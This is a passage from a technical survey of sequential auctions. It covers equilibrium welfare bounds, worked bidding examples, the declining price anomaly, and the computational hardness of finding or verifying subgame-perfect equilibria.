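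Backward induction extends this to the whole sequence. The equilibria of the last round determine how much each bidder gains or loses depending on who wins the round before, and so on back to the first round. A sequence of first-price rounds therefore always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomisation, however the bidders value combinations of items. Simultaneous first-price auctions don't always have such an equilibrium, and a sequential auction may not have one either if two items are sold in the same round.

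There may be many equilibria, so theorists usually discard bids that are weakly dominated, then any bids that become weakly dominated as a result, and so on. Below, a *refined* equilibrium is one that survives every way of doing this.

### Additive bidders and spanning trees

If every bidder is additive, refined equilibria of first-price rounds are efficient. The last item goes to whoever values it most, at about the second-highest value, no matter who won the earlier items. Winning an earlier item therefore doesn't affect later rounds, so bidders can treat each round as a separate auction.

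Paes Leme and colleagues also found a procurement auction that is efficient even though its rounds affect one another. A company wants to connect a set of sites as cheaply as possible, and each possible link has a different contractor who can build it. The company divides the sites into two groups that no purchased link connects. It then holds a first-price auction among the contractors whose links would join the two groups, buys the winner's link, and repeats the process until all the sites are connected.

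Suppose there are three sites, X, Y and Z. The link XY would cost its contractor 2, YZ would cost 5, and XZ would cost 9. The company first auctions a link between Y and the other two sites, so the contractors for XY and YZ compete. The loser will then compete for the second link only against the contractor for XZ, and can win it at a price of about 9, so neither will accept less than 9 now. Each wins in turn at 9. The company gets the two cheapest links and pays the VCG prices, since it would have to use XZ if either link were unavailable.

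The result holds for any network in which the company always has at least two links to choose from, and for any division of the sites it uses along the way. When an efficient link wins, the VCG payments to the other efficient contractors don't change, so they lose nothing by waiting. When an inefficient link wins, those payments can fall but not rise, and any efficient contractor it displaces has a reason to undercut it.

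The theorem applies to any *matroid*, a family of feasible sets in which every subset of a feasible set is feasible, and a smaller feasible set can always be enlarged to another feasible set by adding some member of a larger one. The sets of links that contain no loop form a matroid. The theorem also requires each contractor to control only one link.

### Bidders who want one item

Paes Leme and colleagues proved that when unit-demand bidders don't randomise, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of first-price rounds achieves at least half of the best possible welfare. The *price of anarchy*, the ratio of the best possible welfare to that of the worst such equilibrium, is therefore at most 2. The proof doesn't require knowing what the equilibrium looks like.

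Take a bidder who gets some item in the efficient allocation. Let $v_i$ be her value for that item, $p_i$ the price at which it sells in equilibrium, and $w_i$ her value for what she actually gets. She could follow her equilibrium strategy until the item comes up, bid just above $p_i$ to win it, and then stop bidding. She would have an item worth $v_i$ to her and would have paid $p_i$ on top of her earlier payments. In equilibrium this can't be an improvement, so

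$$v_i - p_i \le w_i.$$

Adding this up over all the bidders who get something in the efficient allocation gives

$$\sum_i v_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i + \sum_i p_i.$$

The left side is the best possible welfare. The first sum on the right is at most the equilibrium welfare. The second sum is too, because no bidder pays more in total than her items are worth to her. The best possible welfare is therefore at most twice the equilibrium welfare. If bidders randomise, a similar argument shows that the equilibrium welfare is at least a quarter of the best possible.

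In the worst example that Paes Leme and colleagues give, the equilibrium loses about a third of the highest possible total value. In a version of it with round numbers, the auctioneer sells items A, B and C in that order to four bidders who want one item each.

| Bidder | Wants | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | A | 1 |
| Rosa | A or C | 100 |
| Sam | B or C | 100 |
| Tess | B | 99 |

The efficient allocation gives A to Rosa, B to Tess and C to Sam, for a welfare of 299. But Rosa can do better by letting Quinn have A. Sam then knows that if he loses B, he will have to compete with Rosa for C and earn nothing. So he outbids Tess for B and pays 99. Nobody is left to compete with Rosa for C, so she gets it for free. Welfare falls to 1 + 100 + 100 = 201.

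Selling the items in the order B, C, A avoids the loss. Rosa knows she can get A for 1 at the end, so she bids no more than 1 for C. Sam can therefore get C for about 1, so he bids no more than 1 for B, and Tess wins it. Everyone pays about 1, which is the VCG price.

Feldman and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that if each bidder wants only one item and values every item she would accept equally, there is always an order of sale that leads to the VCG outcome. The same claim is false when additive bidders also take part, because the items in Olga and Pete's auction are identical and the outcome is inefficient in either order.

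### A hundred lots for almost nothing

Paes Leme and colleagues found that the welfare guarantee disappears when valuations can be any submodular functions. With only four bidders, the welfare loss grows without limit as the number of items increases. Feldman and colleagues then showed that the loss can also grow without limit when every bidder is either additive or unit-demand, even though these valuations satisfy gross substitutes and market-clearing prices therefore exist.

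In a version of their example, two dealers, Uma and Vic, have additive valuations, and both value each of 100 ordinary lots at about 1. After the lots, the auctioneer sells a clock, a map and a globe. Uma values the map at 10 and Vic values the globe at 10, and neither dealer wants the other's item. Walt, a collector, wants only one of the three, no matter which, and would pay slightly less than 10 for it. Xena would pay 10 for the clock.

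If Walt wins the clock, he stops bidding, and the dealers get the map and the globe for nothing. If Xena wins it, Walt bids the map and the globe up to almost 10, and the dealers earn almost nothing on them. Both dealers therefore want Walt to get the clock.

Xena would normally outbid Walt for the clock. But she is a unit-demand bidder who also places a tiny value on the last ordinary lot. If she has already won that lot, the clock adds slightly less than 10 to her total value, and Walt wins it. The dealers therefore want Xena to win the last ordinary lot.

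She can do so only if another small bidder, who values that lot slightly more, has already won the previous lot. He can win that previous lot only if a third small bidder has won the lot before it, and so on back to the first lot. The dealers can get the map and the globe for free only if every ordinary lot goes to its own small bidder, who has almost no use for it.

If Uma bought one of the lots, she would gain about 1, but Vic would no longer have a reason to hold back. He would bid 1 for every remaining lot, so Uma would earn almost nothing on them. Walt would also then compete with her for the map. She would give up nearly 10 to gain 1. Vic is in the same position, so neither dealer buys any of the 100 lots. Welfare is about 30, when it could have been about 130.

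Vic's threat to respond is credible because bidding for the lots is the best thing he can do once the chain is broken. The same behaviour couldn't be an equilibrium if the auctioneer sold everything simultaneously, because Uma would see that Vic was bidding nothing and buy all 100 lots cheaply, leaving him no chance to respond.

The equilibrium is refined, and Feldman and colleagues note that it would be unique if bidders took turns bidding within each round. They also prove that losses can grow in the same way when bidders have additive valuations but hard budget limits.

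The worst-case welfare loss in equilibrium depends on how many items one bidder can use. If no bidder can use more than $k$ items, some allocation that gives each bidder at most one item achieves at least $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. The argument for unit-demand bidders then guarantees at least $1/(2k)$ of the best possible welfare in equilibrium. Examples by Feldman and colleagues show that the loss can grow in proportion to $k$.

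### Second-price rounds

A sealed-bid second-price auction for one item is strategyproof, but a series of them can do worse than a series of first-price auctions. Paes Leme and colleagues show that the loss can be unbounded even with additive bidders. The table gives a small version of their example, with ten ordinary lots followed by items B and C.

| Bidder | Each of the ten lots | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
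| Alma | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bruno | 999 | 1,000 | 999 |
| Carla | 20 | 999 | 0 |

If everyone bids truthfully in every round, Alma wins lots A and C, and Bruno wins lot B. Welfare is 12,000, but Alma and Bruno make a profit of only 1 on each lot they win, because another bidder values it almost as much.

In another subgame-perfect equilibrium, Alma and Bruno bid nothing on the lots, and Carla gets all ten for free. In return, Carla bids nothing on B, so Bruno wins it for free, and Bruno bids nothing on C, so Alma wins it for free. Bruno and Alma each earn 1,000. If anyone departs from this plan, everyone bids truthfully from then on. Alma could buy the first lot for 20 and earn 980, but she would earn only about 10 on everything after that. Her total would be about 990, so she does better to wait for C. Welfare is 2,200.

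The plan relies on the second-price rule. Bruno would take C at the price of 0 that Alma pays, but to win it he would have to outbid her 1,000 and would then pay 1,000. In a first-price round, Alma would have to bid close to 0 to pay close to 0, and Bruno could outbid her cheaply. The proof for unit-demand bidders fails here because it assumes that a bidder can take an item for slightly more than its equilibrium price.

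Paes Leme and colleagues have a more complicated example in which unit-demand bidders avoid dominated bids and the loss is still unbounded. This answers the possible objection that bidding nothing for C in the last round is weakly dominated for Bruno.

### Two buyers of identical items

Theorists know much more about sequential auctions when the items are identical and there are only two buyers. Ian Gale and Mark Stegeman analysed this case in 2001. Each buyer's position depends only on how many items both have won so far, and each round reduces to an ordinary auction. In second-price rounds, a buyer bids

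$$b_i = v_i + u_i(\text{win}) - u_i(\text{lose}),$$

where $v_i$ is the value that one more item would add for her, and $u_i$ is what she expects to earn in later rounds after winning or losing this one.

*The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (Narayan, Prebet and Vetta, 2019) gives an example with two items. Buyer 1 values a first item at 10 and a second at 8, and Buyer 2 values them at 6 and 3. If Buyer 1 wins the first round, she wins the second at a price of 6 and earns 2 in that round. If she loses the first round, she wins the second at 3 and earns 7. She therefore bids 10 + 2 − 7 = 5 in the first round. Buyer 2 loses the second round whether or not he wins the first, so he bids his full value of 6. He wins the first item for 5, and she wins the second for 3.

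Gale and Stegeman proved that every such auction has a refined equilibrium with unique payoffs, and that prices never rise from one round to the next. Both results hold for any valuations the two buyers have, and for both first-price and second-price rounds.

Ahunbay and Vetta (2020) proved in *The Price of Anarchy of Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions* that if each extra item is worth no more to a buyer than the one before, this equilibrium achieves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible welfare. Other researchers had claimed the same bound about a decade earlier, but their proofs contained errors.

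A three-item example shows how the loss happens. Buyer 1 values every item at 6, and Buyer 2 values his first at 4, his second at 3 and his third at 0. Buyer 1 could win all three items by paying 4 for each, or she could wait until Buyer 2 has won two items and wants no more, and then get the last one for free. She earns 6 either way. If ties go to Buyer 2, she waits, and welfare is 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 instead of 18.

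In the worst cases, the efficient allocation gives everything to one buyer. Ahunbay and Vetta show that if she ends up with a fraction $\alpha$ of the items, welfare is at least $1 + \alpha \ln \alpha$ times the maximum. This expression is smallest at $\alpha = 1/e$, where it equals $1 - 1/e$. Longer versions of the three-item example come arbitrarily close to this bound.

When the items may be complements, the guarantee falls to $1/T$ for $T$ items. Suppose Buyer 1 needs all ten items and values the set at 10, while Buyer 2 wants just one and values it at 1. To keep Buyer 2 from winning any, Buyer 1 would have to pay 1 for each item, which would leave her no surplus. She may as well let him win one, in which case the other nine are worthless to her and welfare is 1 instead of 10.

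Even with two buyers, an equilibrium bid can be far higher than the item's value to the bidder. *Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions with No Overbidding* (Ahunbay, Lucier and Vetta, 2020) gives an example with ten items. Buyer 1 values each item at 1. Buyer 2 values each of his first nine at 0.999 and has no use for a tenth. Buyer 1 prefers to let him have nine items almost for free, so that she can get the last one for nothing. But if he lost the first round, she would have no reason to bid low, and he would win nothing. He therefore bids almost 9 for an item worth less than 1 to him, and wins it for about 0.01.

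Such a bid is safe only if he is sure of her plans. If she wrongly believed that he wanted a tenth item, she would have no reason to let him win the others cheaply, and he could lose heavily. Ahunbay and colleagues therefore also studied buyers who never bid more than the next item is worth to them, again assuming that each extra item is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. Prices still never rise, and the welfare guarantee is still $1 - 1/e$. The buyers compete at first, then compete less, and eventually one of them acts like the only buyer in the market.

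### The declining price anomaly

Falling prices are common in real sequential auctions. The economist Orley Ashenfelter noticed in the 1980s that identical lots of wine tended to sell for less later in the same auction. Others have since found this pattern in sales of fish, flowers, fur, jewellery, stamps and condominiums. Economists call it the *declining price anomaly* because expected prices stay constant in the standard model, where risk-neutral bidders with private values want one item each.

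Kim and colleagues list many proposed explanations, including risk aversion, uncertainty about how many items the seller will offer, and rules that let the first winner buy more at the same price. They also note exceptions, such as used-car auctions in New Jersey, where prices rose. Gale and Stegeman's theorem shows that none of these explanations is necessary. With two buyers who may want several items, strategic bidding alone prevents prices from rising, even if both buyers are risk-neutral and know everything about each other.

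Narayan, Prebet and Vetta asked whether the theorem also holds for three or more buyers. They generated random auctions by computer, solved each by backward induction, and looked for one in which the price rose. They found one with three buyers and eight items, in which the price rises and then falls. The buyers have ordinary valuations, in which an extra item is never worth more than an earlier one.

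The first round of that auction shows why three buyers are harder to analyse than two. Buyer 3 values one item at 44, but would pay up to 110 to keep Buyer 1 from winning it. But Buyer 1 stops bidding at 15, and at that price neither Buyer 2 nor Buyer 3 minds losing to the other. The item sells for 15, and a tie-breaking rule decides which of them gets it.

A buyer may prefer that a particular rival win an item, even if she could win it for free. At one point in the eight-item auction, under a different tie-breaking rule, Buyer 3 would end up with 131 if she won the next item for free, 176 if Buyer 2 won it, and 48 if Buyer 1 won it. This cannot happen with two buyers, because winning is then always worth at least as much as letting the other win, before counting the price.

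In this example, whether prices rise depends on the tie-breaking rule. But Narayan and colleagues proved that for every tie-breaking rule, there is some auction in which prices rise.

Such auctions seem to be very rare. Narayan and colleagues simulated 6.24 million auctions with three to five buyers and up to 16 items, and solved each under three tie-breaking rules. The price rose at some point in only 0.0183% of cases, or about one in 5,500, and never in auctions with fewer than five items. The proportion increased slightly with the number of items, but they couldn't test much longer auctions because the number of possible states grows too quickly. The buyers' valuations were random draws, not estimates from real markets, so the exact rate is weak evidence of how often prices should rise in practice.

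### Bidding without the equilibrium

Subgame-perfect equilibria of sequential auctions are complicated, and small changes in values can alter them completely. Narayan, Rayaprolu and Vetta (2021), in *Risk-Free Bidding in Complement-Free Combinatorial Auctions*, therefore think it very unlikely that a bidder's rivals will play their equilibrium strategies. If they don't, her own equilibrium strategy may no longer be good.

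Bidders who don't look ahead may do better as a group. If the auctioneer uses second-price rounds, and every bidder has a submodular valuation and bids what the current item would add to her total value, welfare is at least half the maximum. This follows from an older result by Lehmann and colleagues. In the example with the two dealers, such bidders would reach the efficient allocation, because Uma would buy all 100 lots without worrying about the map.

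An individual bidder can also look for a strategy that guarantees her some profit whatever her rivals do, as long as she knows a limit on what they can spend. Suppose she values all the items together at $B_1$, her rivals can spend at most a smaller amount $B_2$ in total, and her valuation is XOS. She can then guarantee herself a profit of

$$\left(\sqrt{B_1} - \sqrt{B_2}\right)^2$$

in either first-price or second-price rounds, and for some valuations no strategy can guarantee more. If she values the items at 100 and her rivals can spend 25, she is sure of earning 25. If the auctioneer instead sold all the items in simultaneous second-price auctions, she could guarantee herself 75.

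## Why computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium is hard

People say they have "solved" a multi-round auction when they have done any of three things. Theorists *describe* its equilibria by proving a rule that covers every case, such as the rule for what each winner asks in a Name-Your-BAFO auction. A program *computes* an equilibrium by taking particular bidders' values and finding who will win what, and at what price. People *verify* an equilibrium by checking whether proposed strategies form one.

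Describing an equilibrium in general and computing it for a particular auction are different tasks, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. No known formula gives the prices when three or more buyers compete for identical items, yet Narayan and colleagues solved millions of small auctions of this kind by computer. With best and final offers, a theorem describes the equilibrium, but computing who wins can still be hard.

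### The size of the tree

When players move one at a time, backward induction takes time proportional to the size of the game tree, as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. But the tree can be much larger than what a bidder starts with, which is the rules and the bidders' values and may fit on one page.

Suppose four additive bidders compete for ten items, sold one after another. Their values consist of 40 numbers, one for each bidder and item. If each bidder can choose among 100 bids in each round, a round has $100^4 = 10^8$ possible combinations of bids, and the whole auction has $(10^8)^{10} = 10^{80}$ possible bid histories.

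Most of the detail in a history has no bearing on what bidders want next. Without budget limits, money already spent doesn't change the value of the remaining items, and neither do losing bids. If bidders ignore both, only the winners of the earlier items matter, and the number of points at which bidders might have to decide is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \dots + 4^9 = 349{,}525.$$

If the items are also identical, only the number that each bidder has won matters, and 715 decision points remain.

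| What can affect later bids | Decision points |
|---|---|
| Every past bid | about $10^{72}$ |
| Who won each item | 349,525 |
| How many identical items each bidder has won | 715 |
| How many identical items each has won, and how much each has spent | up to about 130 billion |

The last row applies when bidders have budgets, bids are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and winners pay their bids. A high price now leaves the winner with less to spend later, so her rivals care about the price even when they lose. *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (Huang, Devanur and Malec, 2012) calls this the main difficulty in analysing such auctions. The paper describes the equilibrium for two bidders and any number of identical items, whereas earlier work had covered at most two items.

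A computer can easily handle the ten-item auction if bidders have no budgets and the rounds are first-price. It can apply the item-passing procedure of Paes Leme and colleagues at each of the 349,525 points, starting with the last round. But with 30 items there would be about $4 \times 10^{17}$ points, or only 40,920 if the items were identical.

Ascending auctions of several items have even larger trees, because every item stays open until the end. In *Bidding efficiently in Simultaneous Ascending Auctions with budget and eligibility constraints* (2023), Pacaud, Bechler and Coupechoux counted the possibilities for Italy's 2018 sale of 5G spectrum, in which five companies competed for 12 licences over 171 rounds. They assumed complete information and ignored budgets and the rules that penalise inactive bidders. A bidder could face about $10^{35}$ different combinations of prices and provisional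 winners, and the tree has at least $10^{2470}$ paths. They wrote a program that samples possible continuations and picks bids that do well in them, rather than trying to solve a game of this size exactly.

### When a round has several equilibria

In the counts above, we assumed that each decision point has only one equilibrium to pass back to the previous round, but it can have many. Suppose Ann values the last item at \$10 and Ben values it at \$6, and they submit first-price bids in whole cents. For any price between \$6 and \$10, there is a Nash equilibrium in which Ann bids that price and Ben bids a cent less. That makes about 400 equilibria, in which Ann's profit ranges from nothing to \$4. The amount she would pay in the previous round may depend on which equilibrium she expects.

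Theorists can exclude these equilibria by ruling out bids above a bidder's value, but other kinds may remain, and their number grows quickly with the number of rounds. With four bidders, each round can lead to four continuations, one for each winner. Suppose every round has just two equilibria for any given way of playing the later rounds. Then the last round has 2 equilibria, the last two rounds have $2 \times 2^4 = 32$, the last three have $2 \times 32^4$ (about two million), and the last four have about $4 \times 10^{25}$.

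Having players move one at a time removes much, but not all, of this ambiguity. Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas (2026), in *Equilibria of Round-Robin*, study people who take turns picking items, as American sports teams do when they draft new players. In one of their examples, three people with additive values pick from six items, and there are two equilibrium allocations even though nobody values any two bundles equally.

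| First person's first pick | First person's payoff | Second's | Third's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her favourite item | 40 | 34 | 33 |
| Her third favourite | 40 | 40 | 17 |

She gets the same two items either way, so she has no reason to prefer either pick, although the third person would pay her to take her favourite first. Goldberg and colleagues combine scaled copies of this example to show that the number of equilibrium allocations can double with every six items, so there can be more than a thousand with 60 items.

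It can also be hard to tell whether a single simultaneous round has more than one equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002) proved in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that this question is NP-hard for two-player games in general, even when the input lists every payoff. They turn a logical formula into a game that always has one poor equilibrium, and one good equilibrium for each way of making the formula true. Counting the equilibria is therefore at least as hard as counting the formula's solutions. An auction round is a special kind of game, so their theorem doesn't prove that auction rounds are this hard.

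### Choices that alternate

A game with a huge tree may still be easy to solve, because a fast method may not need to search the whole tree. To argue that no fast general method exists, computer scientists show that such a method would also quickly solve a second problem that they have good reason to think is hard. For games with many moves, the second problem is usually deciding whether a *quantified Boolean formula* is true.

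A Boolean formula combines variables that can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). A quantified formula also says who chooses each variable, and in what order. For example,

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; (x \neq y)$$

claims that there is an $x$ that differs from every possible $y$. This is false, because an opponent who sees $x$ can choose the same value for $y$. In the reverse order, $\forall y\, \exists x\, (x \neq y)$ is true, because now $x$ comes second. One can read any such formula as a game between a player who wants to make it true and an opponent who wants to make it false.

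There are about $10^{30}$ ways to assign values to 100 true-or-false variables. A computer can try them all with very little memory, since it can follow one line of play to the end, note the result, erase the rest and go back to the last choice. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input's length, however long it takes. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

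PSPACE contains all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Someone who claims to have solved a sudoku, for example, can show the completed grid. But a proof that the first player wins a formula game generally has to include a good reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, so it can be as large as the game tree. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need exponential time, but almost all computer scientists expect that they do.

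### A scheduling game that evaluates a formula

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos, who proved the theorems on sequential first-price auctions, also showed in *The Curse of Simultaneity* (2012) that computing a subgame-perfect equilibrium can be PSPACE-complete in other games. The paper considers a game in which each player has one job and the players choose machines one after another. A job may take longer on one machine than on another. A player's cost is the total time of all the jobs on her machine, including those that arrive after hers.

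Given any quantified formula, they build a scheduling game whose equilibrium reveals whether the formula is true.

1. Each variable becomes a player with two machines to choose from, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. These players move in the order in which the variables appear in the formula.
2. More players then move, and their choices work out the formula's value. They form NAND gates, logical units that output 0 if both inputs are 1, and output 1 otherwise. Any Boolean formula can be built from NAND gates.
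3. A last group of players passes the result back. If the formula comes out false, their jobs slightly increase the costs of the players who wanted it to be true. If it comes out true, they do the same to those who wanted it to be false.

The gates work because players avoid busy machines. Suppose two input players each signal a 1 by putting a job of length 10 on machine M. A gate player can put her job on M, where it takes no time, or on another machine, where it takes 19. If both inputs are 1, the load on M is 20, so she chooses the other machine. Otherwise the load on M is at most 10, and she joins it. Her choice therefore shows whether both inputs are 1. Two more players reverse the signal, which makes the gate a NAND.

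In the final step, a variable's player has a cost of 1 if the formula has the value she wants and slightly more than 1 if it doesn't, whichever machine she chose. She therefore cares only about the formula's value. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, she foresees how the remaining variables' players will respond and how the gates will process their choices. The formula comes out true in equilibrium exactly when the original quantified formula is true.

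The game has only moderately more players than the formula has symbols, so a fast method for finding equilibrium outcomes would decide quantified formulas quickly. Searching the tree one branch at a time takes little memory, so the problem is also in PSPACE and therefore PSPACE-complete. Paes Leme and colleagues sketch a similar proof for *congestion games*, in which players choose among shared resources that become worse for each user as more people use them.

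The same difficulty arises in other games. *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games* (Ismaili, 2018) proves that finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when travellers choose each road as they reach it and queue behind one another. *Equilibrium Analysis of Customer Attraction Games* (Deng, Gan and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for content producers who choose topics in turn, even if they are all alike.

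These proofs need many players. In *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, Correa, de Jong and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs only two. When two travellers choose routes through a network one after the other, finding the subgame-perfect outcome is NP-hard. If they choose at the same time, a standard algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium quickly.

### Where easy games become hard

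A small change in the rules can make the problem easy. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that if each machine has a fixed cost, split equally among its users, a greedy method finds the subgame-perfect outcome. The method picks the machine that would be cheapest per person if everyone who could use it did, assigns all those people to it, and repeats with whoever is left.

For example, suppose six people each need a machine, and those who choose the same machine share its cost equally. Machine P costs 12 and suits persons 1 to 4, Q costs 10 and suits persons 3 to 6, and R costs 7 and suits persons 1 and 2. If all four people who can use Q choose it, each pays 2.5, less than anyone could pay elsewhere. The last of the four to move will join Q if the other three have. The one before her foresees this, so she joins too, and so on back to the first. Persons 1 and 2 know that nobody else will share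 P with them, so they choose R and pay 3.5 each. The order of moves makes no difference. Kawase, Yamaguchi and Yokoi (2018) report in *Subgame Perfect Equilibria of Sequential Matching Games* that the problem is again PSPACE-complete in more general cost-sharing games.

Kawase and colleagues found an exact boundary between easy and hard cases in a job market. Each employer has one post and makes offers in a fixed order. A worker must accept or refuse each offer immediately and can't change her mind. In their example, three research institutes have the following lists.

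| Institute | Makes offers to |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dina |
| 2 | Emil, then Dina, then Flora |
| 3 | Flora, then Emil |

Institute 1 goes first and institute 3 goes last. Dina and Flora both like institute 2 best, and Emil prefers institute 3. Everyone would rather have some job than none.

Dina receives the first offer, from institute 1. Suppose she refuses it and waits for institute 2, which will approach Emil first. If Emil also refused, Dina would join institute 2, Flora would join institute 3, and Emil would have no job. So Emil would accept, and Dina would have no job. She therefore accepts institute 1's offer. Once Dina has taken that job, Emil can safely refuse institute 2. Institute 2 then makes an offer to Flora, who accepts, and Emil gets the job he wanted at institute 3.

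This market is one of the easy cases, because no worker can receive more than two offers. Kawase and colleagues solve such cases with a *stable matching*, in which no employer and worker would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Their algorithm finds the stable matching that workers like best, fixes the pair in it whose offer comes first, removes that pair and starts again. It also works if no employer has more than two workers on its list. When lists on both sides can have three entries, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because lists of that length are enough to build logic gates.

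Kawase and colleagues ask only whether the first worker will accept. A complete equilibrium specifies an answer at every point in the game tree, so just writing it down could take exponential time.

### Picking items in turn

None of these games involves selling anything. Among the games with a known hardness theorem, the draft that Goldberg and colleagues study is the most like a sequential auction. People in the draft compete for items one at a time but pay nothing for them. As in a sequential auction, they face similar decisions about which items to let a rival have.

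If both people in a two-person draft have additive valuations, an algorithm from 1971 finds an equilibrium in time proportional to the number of items. Goldberg and colleagues proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard if one person's valuation is submodular instead.

Their proof also turns a quantified formula into a game. Alice wants the formula to be true and Bob wants it to be false. Each variable has an item labelled 0, an item labelled 1 and a filler item. The items for earlier variables are worth much more than those for later ones, so Alice and Bob deal with the variables in order.

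For each of Alice's variables, she picks first and takes either the 0 or the 1. Bob takes the other, and she gets the filler. For each of Bob's variables, he picks first, takes either the 0 or the 1, and leaves her the other. By the end, Alice holds one labelled item for each variable, and the labels give each variable a value.

Two prize items remain, and Alice picks first. She always values the plain prize at 1. With ten variables, the other prize is worth 81/80 to her if her assignment makes the formula true, and 79/80 if it doesn't, so she takes the other prize only if the formula is true. Bob also prefers that prize, so he tries to make the formula false. The difference in Alice's value is small enough for her valuation to stay submodular.

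Goldberg and colleagues also proved NP-hardness for 11 people whose valuations come from a small subclass of gross substitutes. Nobody knows how hard the problem is when valuations are additive and the number of people is fixed at three or more.

Hardness results for drafts do not always carry over to auctions, because money can remove the difficulty. Finding the equilibrium of a draft is PSPACE-hard when the number of people is not fixed, even if all their values are additive. But in a series of first-price auctions, bidders with additive values can treat each round separately in refined equilibria, so anyone can work out the result by comparing the bidders' values for one item at a time.

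### Allocation problems inside an equilibrium

Predicting the outcome of an auction can be computationally hard even when the strategic part is easy. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the best-and-final-offer auctions that Gkatzelis and colleagues designed, the buyer gets the efficient set of sellers, so predicting who wins only requires finding that set. Suppose a company needs a storefront, an accounting system, an inventory system and a delivery service, and values the four together at 30 but anything less at 0. Four sellers each offer a fixed package.

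| Seller | Package | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storefront and accounting | 7 |
| 2 | Accounting and inventory | 5 |
| 3 | Inventory and delivery | 6 |
| 4 | Storefront and delivery | 9 |

Sellers 1 and 3 win, because together they cover everything at a cost of 13. Choosing the cheapest package first would lead to sellers 2 and 4, at a cost of 14. With four sellers the best combination is easy to find, but the general problem, called *set cover*, is NP-hard. Computing the equilibrium outcome of these auctions is therefore NP-hard too, although a theorem describes that outcome completely.

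The buyer faces the same difficulty, since the rules require him to choose the best set at the prices the sellers name. If he can't solve that problem, he can't run this auction as designed, and he couldn't run VCG either.

The theorem still saves a lot of work, because a seller can find her best offer by solving a few allocation problems instead of searching the game tree. Computer scientists generally believe that even a long series of such problems is easier to solve than a PSPACE-complete problem.

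### What is proved about auctions with money

The set-cover problem also gives a lower bound on how hard sequential auctions can be. Suppose one large bidder needs a collection of items that covers a list of tasks. Each item also attracts two small bidders who want nothing else and value it equally. If they never bid above their values, competition between them pushes the item's price up to exactly that value. The large bidder therefore faces fixed prices and has to find the cheapest collection that covers all her tasks, so predicting the winners of a sequential auction is NP-hard in general. The difficulty in this example comes entirely from the large bidder's choice of items, since no bidder has to outwit another.

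At least for first-price rounds, finding one equilibrium is no harder than PSPACE, because a program can explore the game tree one branch at a time using only a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody seems to have proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard when items are sold one after another for money, though the results for drafts and scheduling make this plausible when valuations are complicated.

Some games that contain auctions are provably hard to solve. In a *bidding game*, players with budgets bid each turn for the right to move a token along a network, and the winner's payment goes to the others. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) proves that it is PSPACE-hard to decide which of two coalitions can force the outcome it wants, even if the budgets are small. *Computing Threshold Budgets in Discrete-Bidding Games* (Avni, 2022)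 shows that with only two players, the problem is in both NP and coNP. Either answer therefore has a short proof, which is usually taken as a sign that a problem is not NP-hard.

Games with more players are difficult partly because a coalition's total budget doesn't determine its strength. In an example from Avni and Murra, a player with a budget of 3 needs to win one of two rounds against two opponents who have 8 between them. The opponents can stop her if they have 4 each, but not if one of them has all 8.

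In bidding games, players win moves instead of items, unlike in the auctions that governments and firms run. The theorem is also about what a coalition can force, not what happens in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) studies a real auction market, for advertising, and proves that finding the automated bidders' equilibrium is PPAD-hard, a kind of hardness associated with Nash equilibria.

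All these theorems are about the worst case. They imply that no fast method works for every instance, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. An auction with a few bidders and ordinary valuations may still be easy to solve.

### Checking a proposed equilibrium

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study how hard it is to check whether proposed strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium. Their games have a fixed number of rounds and need not be auctions. They assume that each strategy comes as a small program that can choose actions at random, and that each player wants the game to reach one of certain states.

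They proved that checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, which means that it needs at most a polynomial amount of memory, though it could still take exponential time. Checking for Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking for subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore no harder than checking for Nash equilibrium, and probably easier, even though subgame perfection is the more demanding condition. It is probably also easier than finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, which takes exponential time in these games.

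The difference arises because a computer can check subgame perfection separately at each point in the game. In a game with finitely many rounds, a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if nobody, at any point, could gain by changing a single action and then returning to her plan. To check a Nash equilibrium, the computer has to find the best complete change of plan for each player, and the value of an early change may depend on many later ones.

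The small auction in which Ben's empty threat keeps Ann from bidding shows the difference. We can see that their strategies aren't subgame-perfect by looking only at Ben's move, but to confirm that they form a Nash equilibrium, we have to work out Ann's best strategy against the threat for the whole rest of the auction.

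## Private information: hardness and numerical approximation

When bidders don't know one another's values, subgame perfection rules out very few equilibria. A subgame has to begin at a point where the player about to move knows where she is in the game tree, and a bidder who is unsure of a rival's value usually doesn't know this.

In the small auction described earlier, both bidders knew that Ann's value was 12, and subgame perfection excluded Ben's threat to raise to 6 if Ann bid 3. If Ann's value is instead either 12 or 12.5 and only she knows which, Ben can't tell which of two nodes he has reached after she bids, so his move no longer begins a subgame. Subgame perfection then no longer excludes the threat, although Ben would lose 2 by raising at either node. If Ben's value is private too, the only subgame is the whole auction, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

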